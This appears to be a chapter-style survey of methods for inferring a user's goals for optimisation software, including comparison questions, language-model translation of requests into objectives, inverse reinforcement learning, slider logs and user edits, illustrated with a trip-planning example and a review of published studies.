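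Lin and colleagues prove that if users answer without errors, the pair this rule picks is also one of the most valuable questions the assistant could ask, even though the rule ignores what the assistant will do with the answer. After the answer, the assistant can always suggest the option the user chose, so the question leads to at least E[max] on average. No other question can lead to more, because whatever the assistant asks, it will make one suggestion after one answer and perhaps a different one after the other, and the user would do at least as well by choosing directly between those two.

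For example, choosing between the museum and the park would also reveal which kind of traveller this is. The assistant would then suggest either the museum or dropping a stop, so it might as well ask the traveller to choose between those two. That question is also easier to answer. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, either kind of traveller picks the expected option 99.8% of the time, but the traveller who wants to see a lot would pick the expected option between the museum and the park only 88% of the time. If answers follow the probit model, the chosen question's value is at most about 0.43λ below that of the best question with error-free answers.

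### Chosen questions against random ones

Lin and colleagues compared their rule with random questions and with questions chosen to reduce uncertainty, using simulated users who picked the worse option 10% of the time. On design problems such as car safety, their rule did at least as well as both. It worked better when limited to asking about outcomes the designs could probably achieve. Otherwise, it wasted questions on impossible combinations, such as a day with ten sights and eight free hours. In another test, asking all 75 questions in one session worked about as well as spreading them over three, which suggests that an assistant may not need to keep interrupting the user.

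The computation can be slow, though. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports simulations in which finding questions one at a time took an average of 36 to 146 seconds each, depending on the task. Selecting ten at once took about three seconds per question, partly because they came from a prepared list. The batch has to be varied as well as informative, or it may contain ten versions of the same question. In the first four minutes, the system learned more from the batches than from single questions or randomly chosen ones, many of which were redundant.

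These comparisons assume that the user's goal stays the same. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30 of up to 50 comparisons. Before the change, questions chosen by active learning always did better than random ones. With five features to weigh, the better of the two active learning methods usually regained its lead after the change, and it did so within about 20 questions even when the new preferences were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features, both methods often did no better than random questions after the change, and sometimes did worse.

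The assistant's estimate of the goal and its choice of questions both depend on earlier answers. If the goal changes, the assistant keeps refining the old one, whereas randomly chosen questions still cover the full range of possibilities. Keswani and colleagues studied moral judgements, such as who should receive a kidney, but the same problem would arise if a traveller lost interest in museums halfway through planning. One remedy is to give older answers less weight, though this slows learning when the goal has not changed.

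Inconsistent answers are sometimes harmless. The better method kept its advantage when the simulated people made mistakes mainly on close calls, but lost most of it when their weights varied from one question to the next. The advantage also shrank when the model had the wrong form, such as a weighted sum for a person who used if-then rules.

### Six ways to answer

Most of this work varies the questions and takes the form of the answer for granted. Ou and colleagues instead compared six interfaces with 360 people, in a study they wrote in 2022 and posted in October 2026. Half the participants helped an optimiser to summarise news articles, and the other half helped it to adjust the colours of photos. Each person used one interface:

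- rating one result at a time,
- choosing between two results, with ties allowed,
- rating several results at once,
- ranking several results without ties,
- ranking several results with ties,
- placing several results on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", which gives a ranking with ties and distances.

The first four rounds showed roughly random results. After that, the optimiser chose what to show, and people could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to 20 rounds.

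Rating one result at a time took the most rounds, and Ou and colleagues advise against it. Choosing between two results was the quickest per round. Judging a list of results took longer per round, but not significantly longer per result.

Ou and colleagues recommend the ranked list with distances and conclude that it led to higher utility than all the other interfaces in both tasks, but their statistics support this only for the photos. In the text task, the optimiser's estimate of utility was significantly higher with two-way choices than with the recommended list, and the other two ranked lists did about as well as the recommended one. Comparing these estimates is risky because they come from models fitted to different kinds of answer. People were also about equally satisfied with two-way choices and the recommended list.

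The case for lists is stronger when an assistant can ask only a few times and needs to learn as much as possible from each round. Ou and colleagues prefer two-way choices for quick decisions. The optimiser was designed for pairs and then adapted for lists, so lists might do better with an optimiser built for them.

### How many questions a goal takes

The main practical objection to learning from comparisons is that a complex goal could take hundreds of them. A two-way choice has two possible answers, so n choices can distinguish at most 2ⁿ goals. A city with 100 sights has roughly 10³⁰ possible selections of stops, so identifying the right one from scratch would take about 100 choices, all answered perfectly. Keswani and colleagues describe a study of kidney allocation that gave each participant 600 comparisons over ten days. Biyik and colleagues asked ten people for 150 comparisons per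 task, although 70 were enough for sensible simulated driving and 100 for a robot that tossed an object into a basket. Each of those tasks had only four features.

One reply is that the assistant rarely has to start from scratch or learn the whole goal. It can assume that utility depends on a limited number of features, and it only needs to know them well enough to find a good plan. In simulations with ARNAULD, about 25 questions chosen by the tool were enough to produce nearly ideal interfaces, even with forty weights to learn. With one of its two methods for choosing questions, that number was still enough when 10% of the answers were wrong. Learning from random questions was much slower. However, the simulated users' preferences had exactly the form the tool assumed, and real users' preferences may not.

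Another approach is to get more information from each answer. Five plans can be ranked in 120 ways, so one full ranking can carry as much information as almost seven two-way choices. *qEUBO* (2023) extends the rule for choosing pairs to larger sets and reports a substantial benefit from showing more than two options, although earlier work had found only a marginal benefit. Targets can also be efficient. In the magazine-cover study, people using targets were closer to the ideal image by the second round than people using two-way choices or full rankings.

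In *LILO*, Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings and comparisons are too narrow, however well the assistant chooses them. A traveller who writes "nothing before ten, and no more churches" settles many comparisons at once, if the assistant can turn that sentence into an objective.

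## Turning conversation into an objective

Some requests translate almost directly into mathematics. If a traveller writes "nothing before ten, and no more churches", the first half is a constraint on start times, and the second removes churches from the list of candidates. Most requests are vaguer. A traveller who writes "Not too rushed, but I don't want to miss the big sights" hasn't said how rushed is too rushed, which sights are big, or which half matters more if the two conflict. An optimiser needs all three details, and developers now often use a language model to supply them.

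### One sentence, two suggestions

If the model interprets the sentence to mean that the traveller wants a bit of both, it gives equal weight to the two sets of utilities from the day trip example. If it interprets the sentence to mean that missing a big sight is unacceptable, it makes every big sight a requirement, classifies the museum as one, and uses pace only to choose among the remaining plans.

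| Possible change | Utility for seeing a lot | Utility for an unhurried day | Equal weights | Museum required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: add a large museum | +4 | −3 | 0.5 | Allowed |
| B: add a park | +2 | +1 | 1.5 | Not allowed |
| C: drop a stop | −2 | +3 | 0.5 | Not allowed |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not allowed |

The assistant suggests the park if it uses equal weights and the museum if it applies the requirement. Suppose the traveller wants an unhurried day and was only thinking of the cathedral, which is already in the draft. Then the park is worth +1 to them and the museum −3.

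The park has the highest score for any weight on sightseeing between one third and two thirds, so the exact weights don't matter much here. The suggestion changed because the model treated half of the sentence as a requirement and the museum as a big sight, although the traveller had described neither that way.

### How much the model decides

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) found that language models were unreliable at solving optimisation problems by reasoning alone, but could translate constraints and preferences into code for a solver. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) compared a solver with GPT-4 working alone on 24 trip-planning problems. The solver's routes included about 4.5 sights on average and always met the time limit, while GPT-4's included 3.1 and broke the limit once. Newer models would probably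 do better, but a solver can also prove that its plan is the best for the objective it was given.

Most systems therefore keep the optimiser and put the model between it and the user. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), the model helps the user choose from solutions that a solver has already found. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) lets the model pick which of eight candidates to try next. In LAPPI, the model helps decide what the problem contains.

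| System | What the model decides | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| *LISTEN to Your Preferences* | Which finished solution suits the user | The solutions on offer |
| Niwa and colleagues | Which of eight candidates to try next | The candidates and the objectives |
| LILO, by Kobalczyk and colleagues | What to ask, and which of two results the user would prefer | The search method |
| *ParetoChat* | How to combine the objectives | The objectives themselves and the problem's constraints |
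| LAPPI, by Kuroki and colleagues | Which sights to propose, how well each one fits, and how long visits take | The time limit, travel times and form of the objective |

A wrong choice among eight candidates uses up one trial. If the model in LAPPI fails to propose a sight, no plan will include it unless the user thinks of it.

### From free text to comparisons

LILO uses Bayesian optimisation to search, and a language model to make the comparisons that the user would otherwise have to make. Kobalczyk and colleagues designed it for expensive experiments. In one of their test problems, the settings are the thicknesses of five parts at the front of a car, and the results are its mass and two measures of crash safety. The process has six steps:

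1. The model asks general questions about the goal, and the user answers in free text.
2. The software tries a random batch of settings, because it has no estimate of the user's utility yet.
3. The model reads the results and the conversation so far, then asks more questions. These can be general or can refer to particular results.
4. The model summarises the answers, takes pairs of results and labels the one in each pair that the user would prefer.
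5. The software fits a Gaussian process to these labels, using the probit model described earlier, which allows for some wrong labels.
6. An acquisition function uses the Gaussian process to choose the next batch of settings, and the process returns to step 3.

By the end there can be 64 results, or 2,016 pairs, so the model labels a sample of 64 pairs in each round. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried having the model score each result between 0 and 1. Scoring gave less reliable estimates and worse results than comparing pairs, so language models, like people, seem to have difficulty with absolute ratings.

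Labelling pairs means the model does not have to turn a loose remark into a strict rule. In a sample conversation about room comfort, the simulated user says that a floor is comfortable at around 22 to 24 °C, then prefers a room with a floor at 25.5 °C to a colder one. A strict limit based on the first answer would have excluded the preferred room. The simulation's utility function counted any floor between 19 and 26 °C as fully comfortable.

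Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten problems, including car design, room comfort and neural network design. Each run had eight rounds of two questions each. They compared LILO with four alternatives, two of which had the language model itself propose new settings. The other two used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with either two error-free comparisons or two exact utility scores per round.

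LILO did best overall, especially in the early rounds. When the language model proposed the settings itself, it sometimes started well but then hardly improved. One free-text answer per round could help more than 8 to 16 comparisons or scores. On problems built from a standard mathematical test function, the model's labels were right about 85% of the time in the first round and over 90% later.

Llama 3.3, an open language model, took the place of a human user in these tests. It received a description of the utility function, the true utility of every result, and instructions not to reveal the formula. Kobalczyk and colleagues wrote the user's opening messages in advance, and some revealed a lot about the goal. The table shows the best utility found after two and eight rounds for three goals on the same test function.

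| What the opening message reveals | LILO | Comparisons | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal value of every outcome | 0.42, then 0.69 | 0.31, then 0.50 | 0.33, then 0.54 |
| A threshold for every outcome | 0.77, then 0.86 | 0.68, then 0.83 | 0.71, then 0.86 |
| That every outcome should be high | 0.66, then 0.76 | 0.63, then 0.74 | 0.63, then 0.76 |

LILO's largest lead is in the first row, where utility depended only on the distance from the ideal values, so the user had stated the whole goal in one sentence. The other methods had to infer it. This shows how much information a sentence can carry, but a traveller who could write that sentence would have no unstated goal. In the other two rows, optimisation using exact scores had caught up with LILO by the eighth round. In 16-round runs, the conventional methods sometimes overtook it.

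### From a request to solver settings

*ParetoChat* starts from a problem whose objectives and constraints developers have already defined. The model turns each request into a scalarisation, which is a rule for combining several objectives into one. It can use weights, target levels or a strict order of priority, and can add limits on individual objectives. A solver then finds a plan, which the model presents with a description of the rule.

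In a sample session about food deliveries, the user trades off cost against delivery time without having to say how many euros a minute is worth. They first ask for a balance between the two. The model chooses equal weights, and the solver finds a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes per delivery. When the user asks for around 30 minutes, the new plan takes 34 minutes and costs €25,000. The user says the cost has gone up too much and asks for something in between, and the next plan takes 35 minutes and costs €14,000.

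Even a perfect translation can only use the rules that the solver supports. *ParetoChat* expresses this limit as

max V(z\*(f)) over f in F ≤ max V(z(x)) over x in X,

where F is the set of supported rules, z\*(f) is the result the solver returns under rule f, X is the set of feasible plans, z(x) is the result of plan x, and V is its value to the user. The left side is the best result that any wording could lead to, and the right side is the best result that exists.

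A solver may be unable to represent even a request as simple as "balance sightseeing and rest". If it accepts weights but not targets, no wording of the request will produce the balanced plan that weighted sums missed in the earlier example.

*ParetoChat* tested its system with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both the assistant and the simulated user, and used a hidden value function to score the plans. Unlike the simulated user in LILO's tests, this one had no description of its own goal and could learn a plan's score only after receiving it, which makes it more like a traveller who is still working out what they like.

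The comparison covered the reference-point method, in which users set target levels, and NIMBUS, in which they say which objectives should improve and which may worsen. The table gives averages for one type of problem, choosing items under a weight limit with three objectives. It covers only the cases where the hidden function was a weighted sum. The shortfall is the gap between the chosen solution and the best one, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst efficient solutions.

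| Method | Requests | Solutions reviewed | Shortfall | Runs that found the best solution, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ParetoChat* | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.2% | 1 |
| *ParetoChat*, with instructions to keep going | 13.4 | 10.9 | 1.7% | 9 |
| Reference point | 6.5 | 18.1 | 1.6% | 7 |
| NIMBUS | 7.3 | 17.8 | 6.4% | 0 |

The chat interface showed the user far fewer solutions than the other methods, mainly because it returns one per request and they can return several. It did not reduce the number of requests, and on this problem it needed about twice as many to match the reference-point method. When the hidden function was non-linear, it had the largest average shortfall on all four types of problem, though never more than 3.5%. Its results were also less consistent in several tests, with a few poor runs among many good ones.

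### A mistranslation in the courier data

*ParetoChat* also describes a trial on past data from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, in which a user looked for good ways to assign 449 orders to 284 couriers. The user first asked to minimise pickup duration, the time couriers spend travelling to collect orders, and the model correctly made this the top priority. The user then asked in almost the same words to minimise delivery delay. This time the model instead gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and the other two objectives 0.1 each, and the solver found a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes.

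The user asked for the lowest possible delay. The model kept the same weights, so the plan did not change. When the user repeated the request, the model raised the weight to 0.9, and the delay fell to 285 minutes.

The plan with 285 minutes of delay saved three minutes of delay but needed 35 more minutes of pickup travel. With weights of 0.8 on delay and 0.1 on travel, that saving is worth 3 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 24 minutes of travel, so the solver correctly rejected the plan. With weights of 0.9 and 0.05, the saving is worth 54 minutes, so the solver accepts it. But the user had asked for the minimum delay and hadn't offered to accept any more delay in return for less travel.

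Finally, the user told the system to use the lexicographic method, the technical name for a strict order of priority. The delay stayed at 285 minutes. Another objective, pickup delay, rose from 4 minutes to 10 because this solver does not guarantee the best answer. The mistranslation led the user to make three extra requests but made the plan only slightly worse. The harm could have been greater if a much lower delay had been possible, since the user would have had no sign that the solver was still accepting more delay in exchange for less travel.

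### Building the problem itself

ParetoChat needs someone to define the problem first, which nobody will have done for one person's day in Vienna. In LAPPI, the user names a city and describes their interests, and GPT-4 suggests sights with reasons. The user picks some and describes the kind of day they want. GPT-4 then gives each sight a score from 0 to 10 and estimates how long to spend there. Google Maps supplies the travel times, the user sets a time limit, and a solver looks for the route that maximises

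total score − 0.1 × total time

within that limit.

This objective favours a full day. If time is measured in hours, as the visit lengths are, a sight that scores only 2 and takes three hours still adds 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 to the total, so the solver will usually include it if it fits. A traveller who wants free time would have to lower the time limit or get the model to lengthen the visits. The tests of the solver also favoured full days, since they counted unused time as a fault and extra sights as a success.

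Kuroki and colleagues asked 12 people to plan walking trips in three cities they had never visited, with 20 minutes for each. The participants used two versions of LAPPI, one with a single language model suggesting sights and one with two, and a set of ordinary tools that included Google Maps, Google Search and ChatGPT. They rated both versions of LAPPI as easier and more efficient than the ordinary tools, were more confident in the resulting plans, and thought the suggested sights reflected their preferences better. Using a second model made no significant difference.

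LAPPI and ordinary tools did not differ significantly in how well people thought the final plans reflected their preferences, or in how suitable the visit lengths were. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The clearest gain was that all of LAPPI's plans met the ten-hour limit, while 4 of the 12 plans made with ordinary tools exceeded it. LAPPI therefore seems more useful for producing workable plans with little effort than for discovering what people want.

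LAPPI also cannot add new kinds of constraint. A traveller might ask for an early lunch or mention that money is tight, but the optimisation problem doesn't include lunch times or a budget. Kuroki and colleagues suggest having the model write such constraints itself, though this would give it more chances to make mistakes.

### Choosing from the optimiser's candidates

Niwa and colleagues give the model a much narrower role. A designer types a request, Bayesian optimisation generates eight varied candidates, and the model picks the one that fits the request best and explains why. The designer can test that candidate, adjust it with sliders or ask again. Even if the model misreads the request, the designer gets a candidate that the optimiser rates as worth trying.

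In the first of two studies, 18 people with design or software experience adjusted five settings of a web app to do well on two measures, such as revenue and user ratings. The scores came from formulas rather than tests with real users. Participants felt more in control with the language interface than when the optimiser chose for them, and about as much as when they worked by hand. Twelve of the 18 liked the language interface best.

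However, the optimiser found better trade-offs when it worked alone, and the language interface was not significantly better than working by hand. This is probably because the model often did not choose the candidate that the optimiser rated highest. Whether this is a real loss depends on what the designers wanted, because the researchers scored only the two measures. Meeting a designer's request for something else, such as a less cluttered page, might not improve the score.

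The second study compared the language interface with a tool in which designers mark ranges of settings to avoid. The 12 participants got similar results with both and found the language interface less demanding, but felt more in control with the other tool. Across both studies, 91% of the 187 requests described an outcome, such as higher accuracy, and only 17% mentioned a setting. Some requests, such as one to ignore revenue and prioritise user ratings, would be hard to express with sliders.

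Even in the narrow job, the model has to pick a candidate that falls short if a designer asks for a score of at least 80 and none of the eight reaches it. Some participants learned to make broader requests and felt that the system then understood them better. But a request like "improve overall performance" will fit at least one candidate almost whatever the model does. The designers were adapting their requests to what the tool could deliver, so an unusual wish could get lost.

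### Assumptions in the gaps

In all of these systems, the model has to produce an answer even when the user's words don't determine one. In LILO, it must choose one result from every pair. If two plans differ only in the length of lunch, and the traveller has never mentioned lunch, the model still picks one, and the Gaussian process treats that choice like any other label.

The probit model can handle scattered labelling mistakes, because they tend to cancel out, but not a consistent bias. If the language model labels every unclear pair as though tourists want more sights, more labels will only make the software more certain of the wrong goal. The accuracy figures for LILO's labels are weak evidence about this risk, because the outcomes in that test were abstract quantities with no everyday meaning, so the language model had no assumptions about tourists to apply.

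Background knowledge is also one of the main reasons to use a language model. On the car and comfort problems, LILO performed better at the start when the model received a message explaining what the quantities meant. With the background knowledge that most visitors to Paris want to see the Eiffel Tower, an assistant usually doesn't need to ask the user about it. But the user cannot tell which parts of the objective came from them and which came from a guess about people in general.

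Some of these guesses concern facts, and others concern what the traveller wants. If LAPPI's model allows one hour for a museum that takes three, the solver can produce a plan that looks relaxed but leaves the traveller running between stops. A better model might estimate the time correctly, but it still could not infer from "the big sights" whether this traveller wants to visit the museum.

### Showing the translation for correction

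*ParetoChat* shows users how the model has interpreted their words so that they can correct mistakes, and treats this as a necessary safeguard. The courier trial gives some support for this, since the user eventually got the right rule, but that user knew to ask for the lexicographic method. A traveller who reads "sightseeing 0.5, pace 0.5" probably won't know whether it is wrong, or what to ask for instead.

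The explanation can also be inaccurate. In the sample delivery session, ParetoChat told the user that it had looked for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes, and offered a 34-minute plan. However, a plan with a delivery time of exactly 30 minutes was feasible, at a cost of €100,000. The rule also considered cost, which was sensible because the user had earlier asked for balance, but the user could easily have concluded that 34 minutes was the fastest time available.

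Niwa and colleagues expected explanations to increase trust, but found no significant difference in trust between the tool that gave explanations and the tool with marked ranges. Some participants found the explanations reassuring or used them to plan their next request. Others were unsure how far the system was following their instructions, whereas in the tool with marked ranges they could see which ranges they had excluded. Telling them that no candidate reached 80 and that the closest reached 74 might have helped more than giving a reason for the choice.

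*SAILOR* (2026) is more selective. It looks for choices in the first translation that the user's words do not support, then asks about the ones that most affect the current model. This brought the objective values closer to the correct ones in every dataset, although the answers in the tests were unusually informative. Using the solver to work out which choices mattered most did not clearly help. The answers also couldn't repair a problem that had been set up in the wrong form. For the day trip, asking how much weight to give pace would not help if the museum should have been optional.

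The assistant would probably do better to show the assumption with its effect: "I took the museum to be a sight you don't want to miss. If it isn't, I'd add the park instead." The traveller can answer this without knowing about weights or constraints, and the answer settles both the guess about the museum and the choice between the two suggestions. The assistant has to run the optimiser a second time, which takes little computation for a day trip but may take a lot for a large problem.

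This only works for assumptions the model has identified as assumptions. It also relies on the traveller reading the message, and many people will skip it and go straight to the map. If they then delete the museum, the assistant learns something from the deletion instead.

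## Inferring the goal from what the user does

When a traveller deletes a museum from a suggested itinerary, the assistant gets evidence about their goals without asking a question. This evidence takes no extra effort from the user, and it can reflect wishes they would never think to mention. The assistant still has to interpret it by working out which goals would make the action sensible.

### Working backwards from actions

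Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from actions, whereas planning software normally starts with a goal and searches for good actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function scores each situation a person passes through, and the utility of a course of action is the sum of those scores, often with later ones counting for less. The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For the trip, a state is a draft of the day and an action is a change to the draft.

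Behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function. If every state has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so this reward function is consistent with anything the traveller does. Doubling every reward also leaves the best actions unchanged. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the same behaviour is typically optimal for infinitely many reward functions.

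Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the observed actions with prior knowledge to get a probability for each possible reward function, so the software doesn't have to commit to one. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal given action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action given goal).

The first factor on the right is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The second comes from a user model, which predicts how someone with that goal would behave. The softmax rule can serve as this model, so we don't have to assume that people act optimally.

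### The dropped stop in numbers

Suppose the assistant initially thinks the traveller is equally likely to want to see as much as possible or have an unhurried day. The traveller can add the museum (A), add the park (B), drop a stop (C) or leave the draft alone. They drop a stop. The assistant uses the softmax rule with β = 0.5.

It first calculates exp(0.5 × u) for each option under each goal, using the utilities from the earlier table. It then divides each result by the total for that goal, which gives the probability of each choice.

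| Option | Wants to see a lot: exp(0.5u) | Probability | Wants an unhurried day: exp(0.5u) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: add a large museum | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| B: add a park | 2.718 | 0.237 | 1.649 | 0.224 |
| C: drop a stop | 0.368 | 0.032 | 4.482 | 0.609 |
| No change | 1.000 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 0.136 |
| Total | 11.475 | 1 | 7.354 | 1 |

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the traveller wants an unhurried day:

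(0.5 × 0.609) / (0.5 × 0.609 + 0.5 × 0.032) = 0.95.

Dropping a stop is about 19 times as likely if the traveller wants an unhurried day as if they want to see a lot, so the odds in favour of an unhurried day move from 1:1 to 19:1. If the assistant had started out 80% sure that the traveller wanted to see a lot, the same action would have raised the probability that they wanted an unhurried day from 20% to 83%.

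Other actions would have been less informative. Adding the park would have left the probability at 0.49, because both kinds of traveller choose it about equally often. Leaving the draft alone would have raised the probability to 0.61, since someone who wanted to see a lot would probably have added something.

The probability also depends on two things the assistant may not know. It rises with how reliably the traveller chooses, from 0.64 at β = 0.1 to 0.997 at β = 1. It also depends on which options the traveller considered. If they were choosing only between dropping a stop and leaving the draft alone, they did not turn down the museum, and the probability is 0.75.

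The calculation compares only two goals, so it would give 0.95 even if the traveller had dropped the stop because it was closed that day. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) points out that such Bayesian methods typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple goals.

A single change may also be part of a longer plan, such as dropping a church to make room for a museum. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a softmax rule that scores an action by the estimated cost of the best plan that follows it, given what the person believes. It infers the goal and the beliefs together. This would help with a traveller who thinks the museum takes an hour, but the assistant has to consider many more combinations of goals and beliefs.

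### Learning from slider movements

A designer adjusting a photo has far more than two possible goals. The slider tool by Koyama and Goto therefore uses the way the designer moves the sliders to estimate a score for every combination of settings.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.3. The designer drags the slider up to 0.8, finds the photo too bright, goes back to 0.5, finds that too dark, and releases the slider at 0.6. The tool treats everything from pressing the mouse button to releasing it as one session and extracts one preference from it, with the release point as the preferred setting. Koyama and Goto compare three rules for choosing which settings to count as less preferred.

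| Rule | What 0.6 is preferred to | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Point | 0.3 | Leaves out settings the designer tried and rejected |
| All Points | Every earlier position the tool recorded | Includes positions that may be as good or better |
| Turning Points | 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 | Includes any accidental change of direction |

The Initial Point rule is the most cautious, but it leaves some evidence unused. If the designer tries a brighter photo and then returns the slider to exactly where it began, the rule compares the setting with itself, which provides no information. Under the Turning Points rule, the assistant would infer from the same movement that the brighter setting was worse.

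The All Points rule has the opposite problem. People often let go near the best position without finding it exactly, so one of the positions they passed may be better than the one they chose. In the example, the slider also passes 0.6 on its way up to 0.8, so the rule can record nearly the same setting as both preferred and rejected. The rule is also slow, because the time to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of points.

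Turning points are more informative because the designer has usually just seen the photo get worse. But the formula counts every reversal, however small, so an unsteady hand can produce a false turning point.

Koyama and Goto recommend the Turning Points rule after trying all three rules on about 25 seconds of movement with two sliders. The Initial Point rule estimated the goal less well and was more likely to suggest settings at the extreme ends of the sliders. The other two rules led to similar suggestions. One short example is weak evidence for a general ranking, though the reasons behind the ranking are plausible.

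### From preferences to three suggestions

The tool models the designer's choice of release point with the softmax rule, setting β to 1 and treating the settings the designer rejected as the other options. It assumes the unknown score follows a Gaussian process and finds the most probable scores given all the sessions so far. Each point includes the positions of all the sliders, so the model can learn that high brightness works with low contrast but not with high contrast.

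An acquisition function then picks the three suggestions. To avoid near-duplicates, the tool picks them one at a time and calculates the uncertainty for each one as if it had already tried the previous ones. In a typical session on a 2021 laptop chip, the whole process took an average of 18 milliseconds for the first ten slider movements and 122 milliseconds for the 21st to 30th.

The designer doesn't have to accept a suggestion whole. Each one has its own blending slider, which sets the new design to

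(1 − t) × current design + t × suggestion,

where t runs from 0 to 1. If the current brightness and contrast are 0.6 and 0.4, and the suggestion has 0.9 and 0.2, then t = 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.3. The designer can therefore move several settings at once towards a promising design and stop partway.

Blending gives the tool more evidence, because the tool records that the designer prefers the blend to the previous design and to all three suggestions. The designer can also ask for three new suggestions, and the tool then records that the current design is better than the three discarded ones. Both are rather strong assumptions. A designer who blends in one suggestion may not have looked closely at the other two, and one who asks for more may just be curious.

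### Assumptions behind the slider method

The method assumes that the designer's goal stays fixed. Koyama and Goto expect the model to adapt quickly in many cases if the goal changes, and suggest giving old evidence less weight or adding a button that discards it.

It also assumes that the designer tries to improve the design every time they move a slider. Someone learning the software might drag the contrast to its maximum just to see what it does and let go there, and the tool would record the extreme setting as an improvement. Because the model is probabilistic, later movements can outweigh an occasional mistake. Koyama and Goto did not test how often the assumption holds, but it is probably weakest at the start of a session, when people are exploring and the model has little other evidence.

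The evidence for the tool consists of demonstrations. In one, the same 3D model with six sliders became a vase, a plate and a pen holder, and the suggestions adapted to each. The others used 12 sliders for photo colours and eight for a rusted metal surface. Together they show that one method can adapt to quite different goals without a built-in standard for any of them. Koyama and Goto left for later work the question of whether designers get better results or work faster with the tool.

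The method needs between two and about twenty sliders, an instant preview, and a design that changes gradually as each slider moves. A trip plan doesn't meet the last condition, because a museum is either in it or not. But an assistant could still use the idea behind turning points. If a traveller adds the museum, looks at the new timetable and then removes the museum, they probably prefer the plan without it.

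### Learning an objective from interaction logs

Sliders produce clear comparisons, but most software only has logs of what users clicked and what they saw next. The Interactive System Optimizer, introduced in *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2019), uses such logs to infer an objective and then changes the software to serve it.

It models the user as someone moving between states, such as the pages of a search engine, and collecting an unseen reward in each. It then repeats four steps:

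1. It estimates the rewards with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method applies a softmax rule to whole paths, so that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.
2. It works out how a user with those rewards would best behave in the current system.
3. It reverses the roles. The user's behaviour is now fixed, and the system chooses which state follows each action so as to maximise the user's total reward.
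4. Users adapt to the new system and produce new logs.

A trip planner's logs might show that people who open a packed plan keep deleting stops until they reach a relaxed one. The optimiser would infer that relaxed plans have high rewards, and would make them quicker to reach.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated systems, each with 64 states and four actions. A random quarter of the states in each system had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. In each round, the method had to infer which states were rewarding from 15,000 paths of 30 to 40 steps. It improved the systems for the simulated users even when their behaviour was noisy, but results generally worsened as the noise increased. When each action could lead to only two states, noise slowed the improvement but did not change its final level.

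The method did worse when each action could lead to many different states. This was partly because, as the system improved, the simulated users increasingly passed through the same states. The logs then contained less information about other states, and the reward estimates got worse. A real planner could have the same problem if it steered everyone to relaxed plans so quickly that nobody tried a busy one.

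The tests also leave out much of what makes real logs hard to interpret. All the paths in a log came from one kind of user with a single goal, and the method was given the right form of reward function. Li and colleagues assume that continued use indicates some satisfaction, the same assumption the party host made about the guest and the potato chips.

### Learning from edits

Users also reveal preferences when they correct an assistant's work. Most recent research on this concerns writing assistants, but the reasoning applies to plans too. Suppose a traveller receives a plan, replaces the museum with a park and adds a café. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, distinguish three ways to learn from such an edit:

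- The edited plan is an example of what the assistant should have produced.
- The edited plan is better than the original.
- The number of changes is a cost, which shows how far the original was from acceptable.

If the traveller stops editing once the plan is tolerable, the first interpretation teaches the assistant to produce tolerable plans. Under the second, the assistant learns only that the edits were improvements, which is safer here but doesn't show how good the final plan is. Misra and colleagues prove that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. They therefore train a separate version of the assistant on each kind of evidence, and one on a mixture. While the assistant is in use, their method tries the versions and increasingly favours the one that needs the least editing. In tests with simulated users, this did better than relying on one kind of evidence.

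An unedited draft is hard to interpret. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out that a draft satisfying 65% of a user's preferences can look the same as one satisfying all of them if the user edits neither. The draft also influences what the user writes. Their method, PROSE, learns from texts the user wrote without help. A language model describes the user's preferences, writes a text from that description, compares it with the user's own text and revises the description. It then checks each preference against earlier samples and removes those without enough support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, an earlier method for inferring preferences from edits, though the users were again language models.

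Simulated users can make this problem look too easy. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two simple methods that learn from edits to summaries. One shows the language model the user's five latest edits, and the other keeps a written list of inferred preferences. When GPT-4o played the user, both methods needed only one edited summary to beat an assistant that learned nothing.

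With 30 people, the first method brought no significant improvement over ten summaries. The second did, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because everyone in the group seemed to have just cut sentences, possibly out of fatigue. They conclude that neither method helped. The groups had only 8 to 13 members after many exclusions, and both the methods and the language model were behind the state of the art, so better systems might succeed. But the people's edits, which often just deleted parts, were clearly harder to learn from than GPT-4o's thorough and consistent rewrites.

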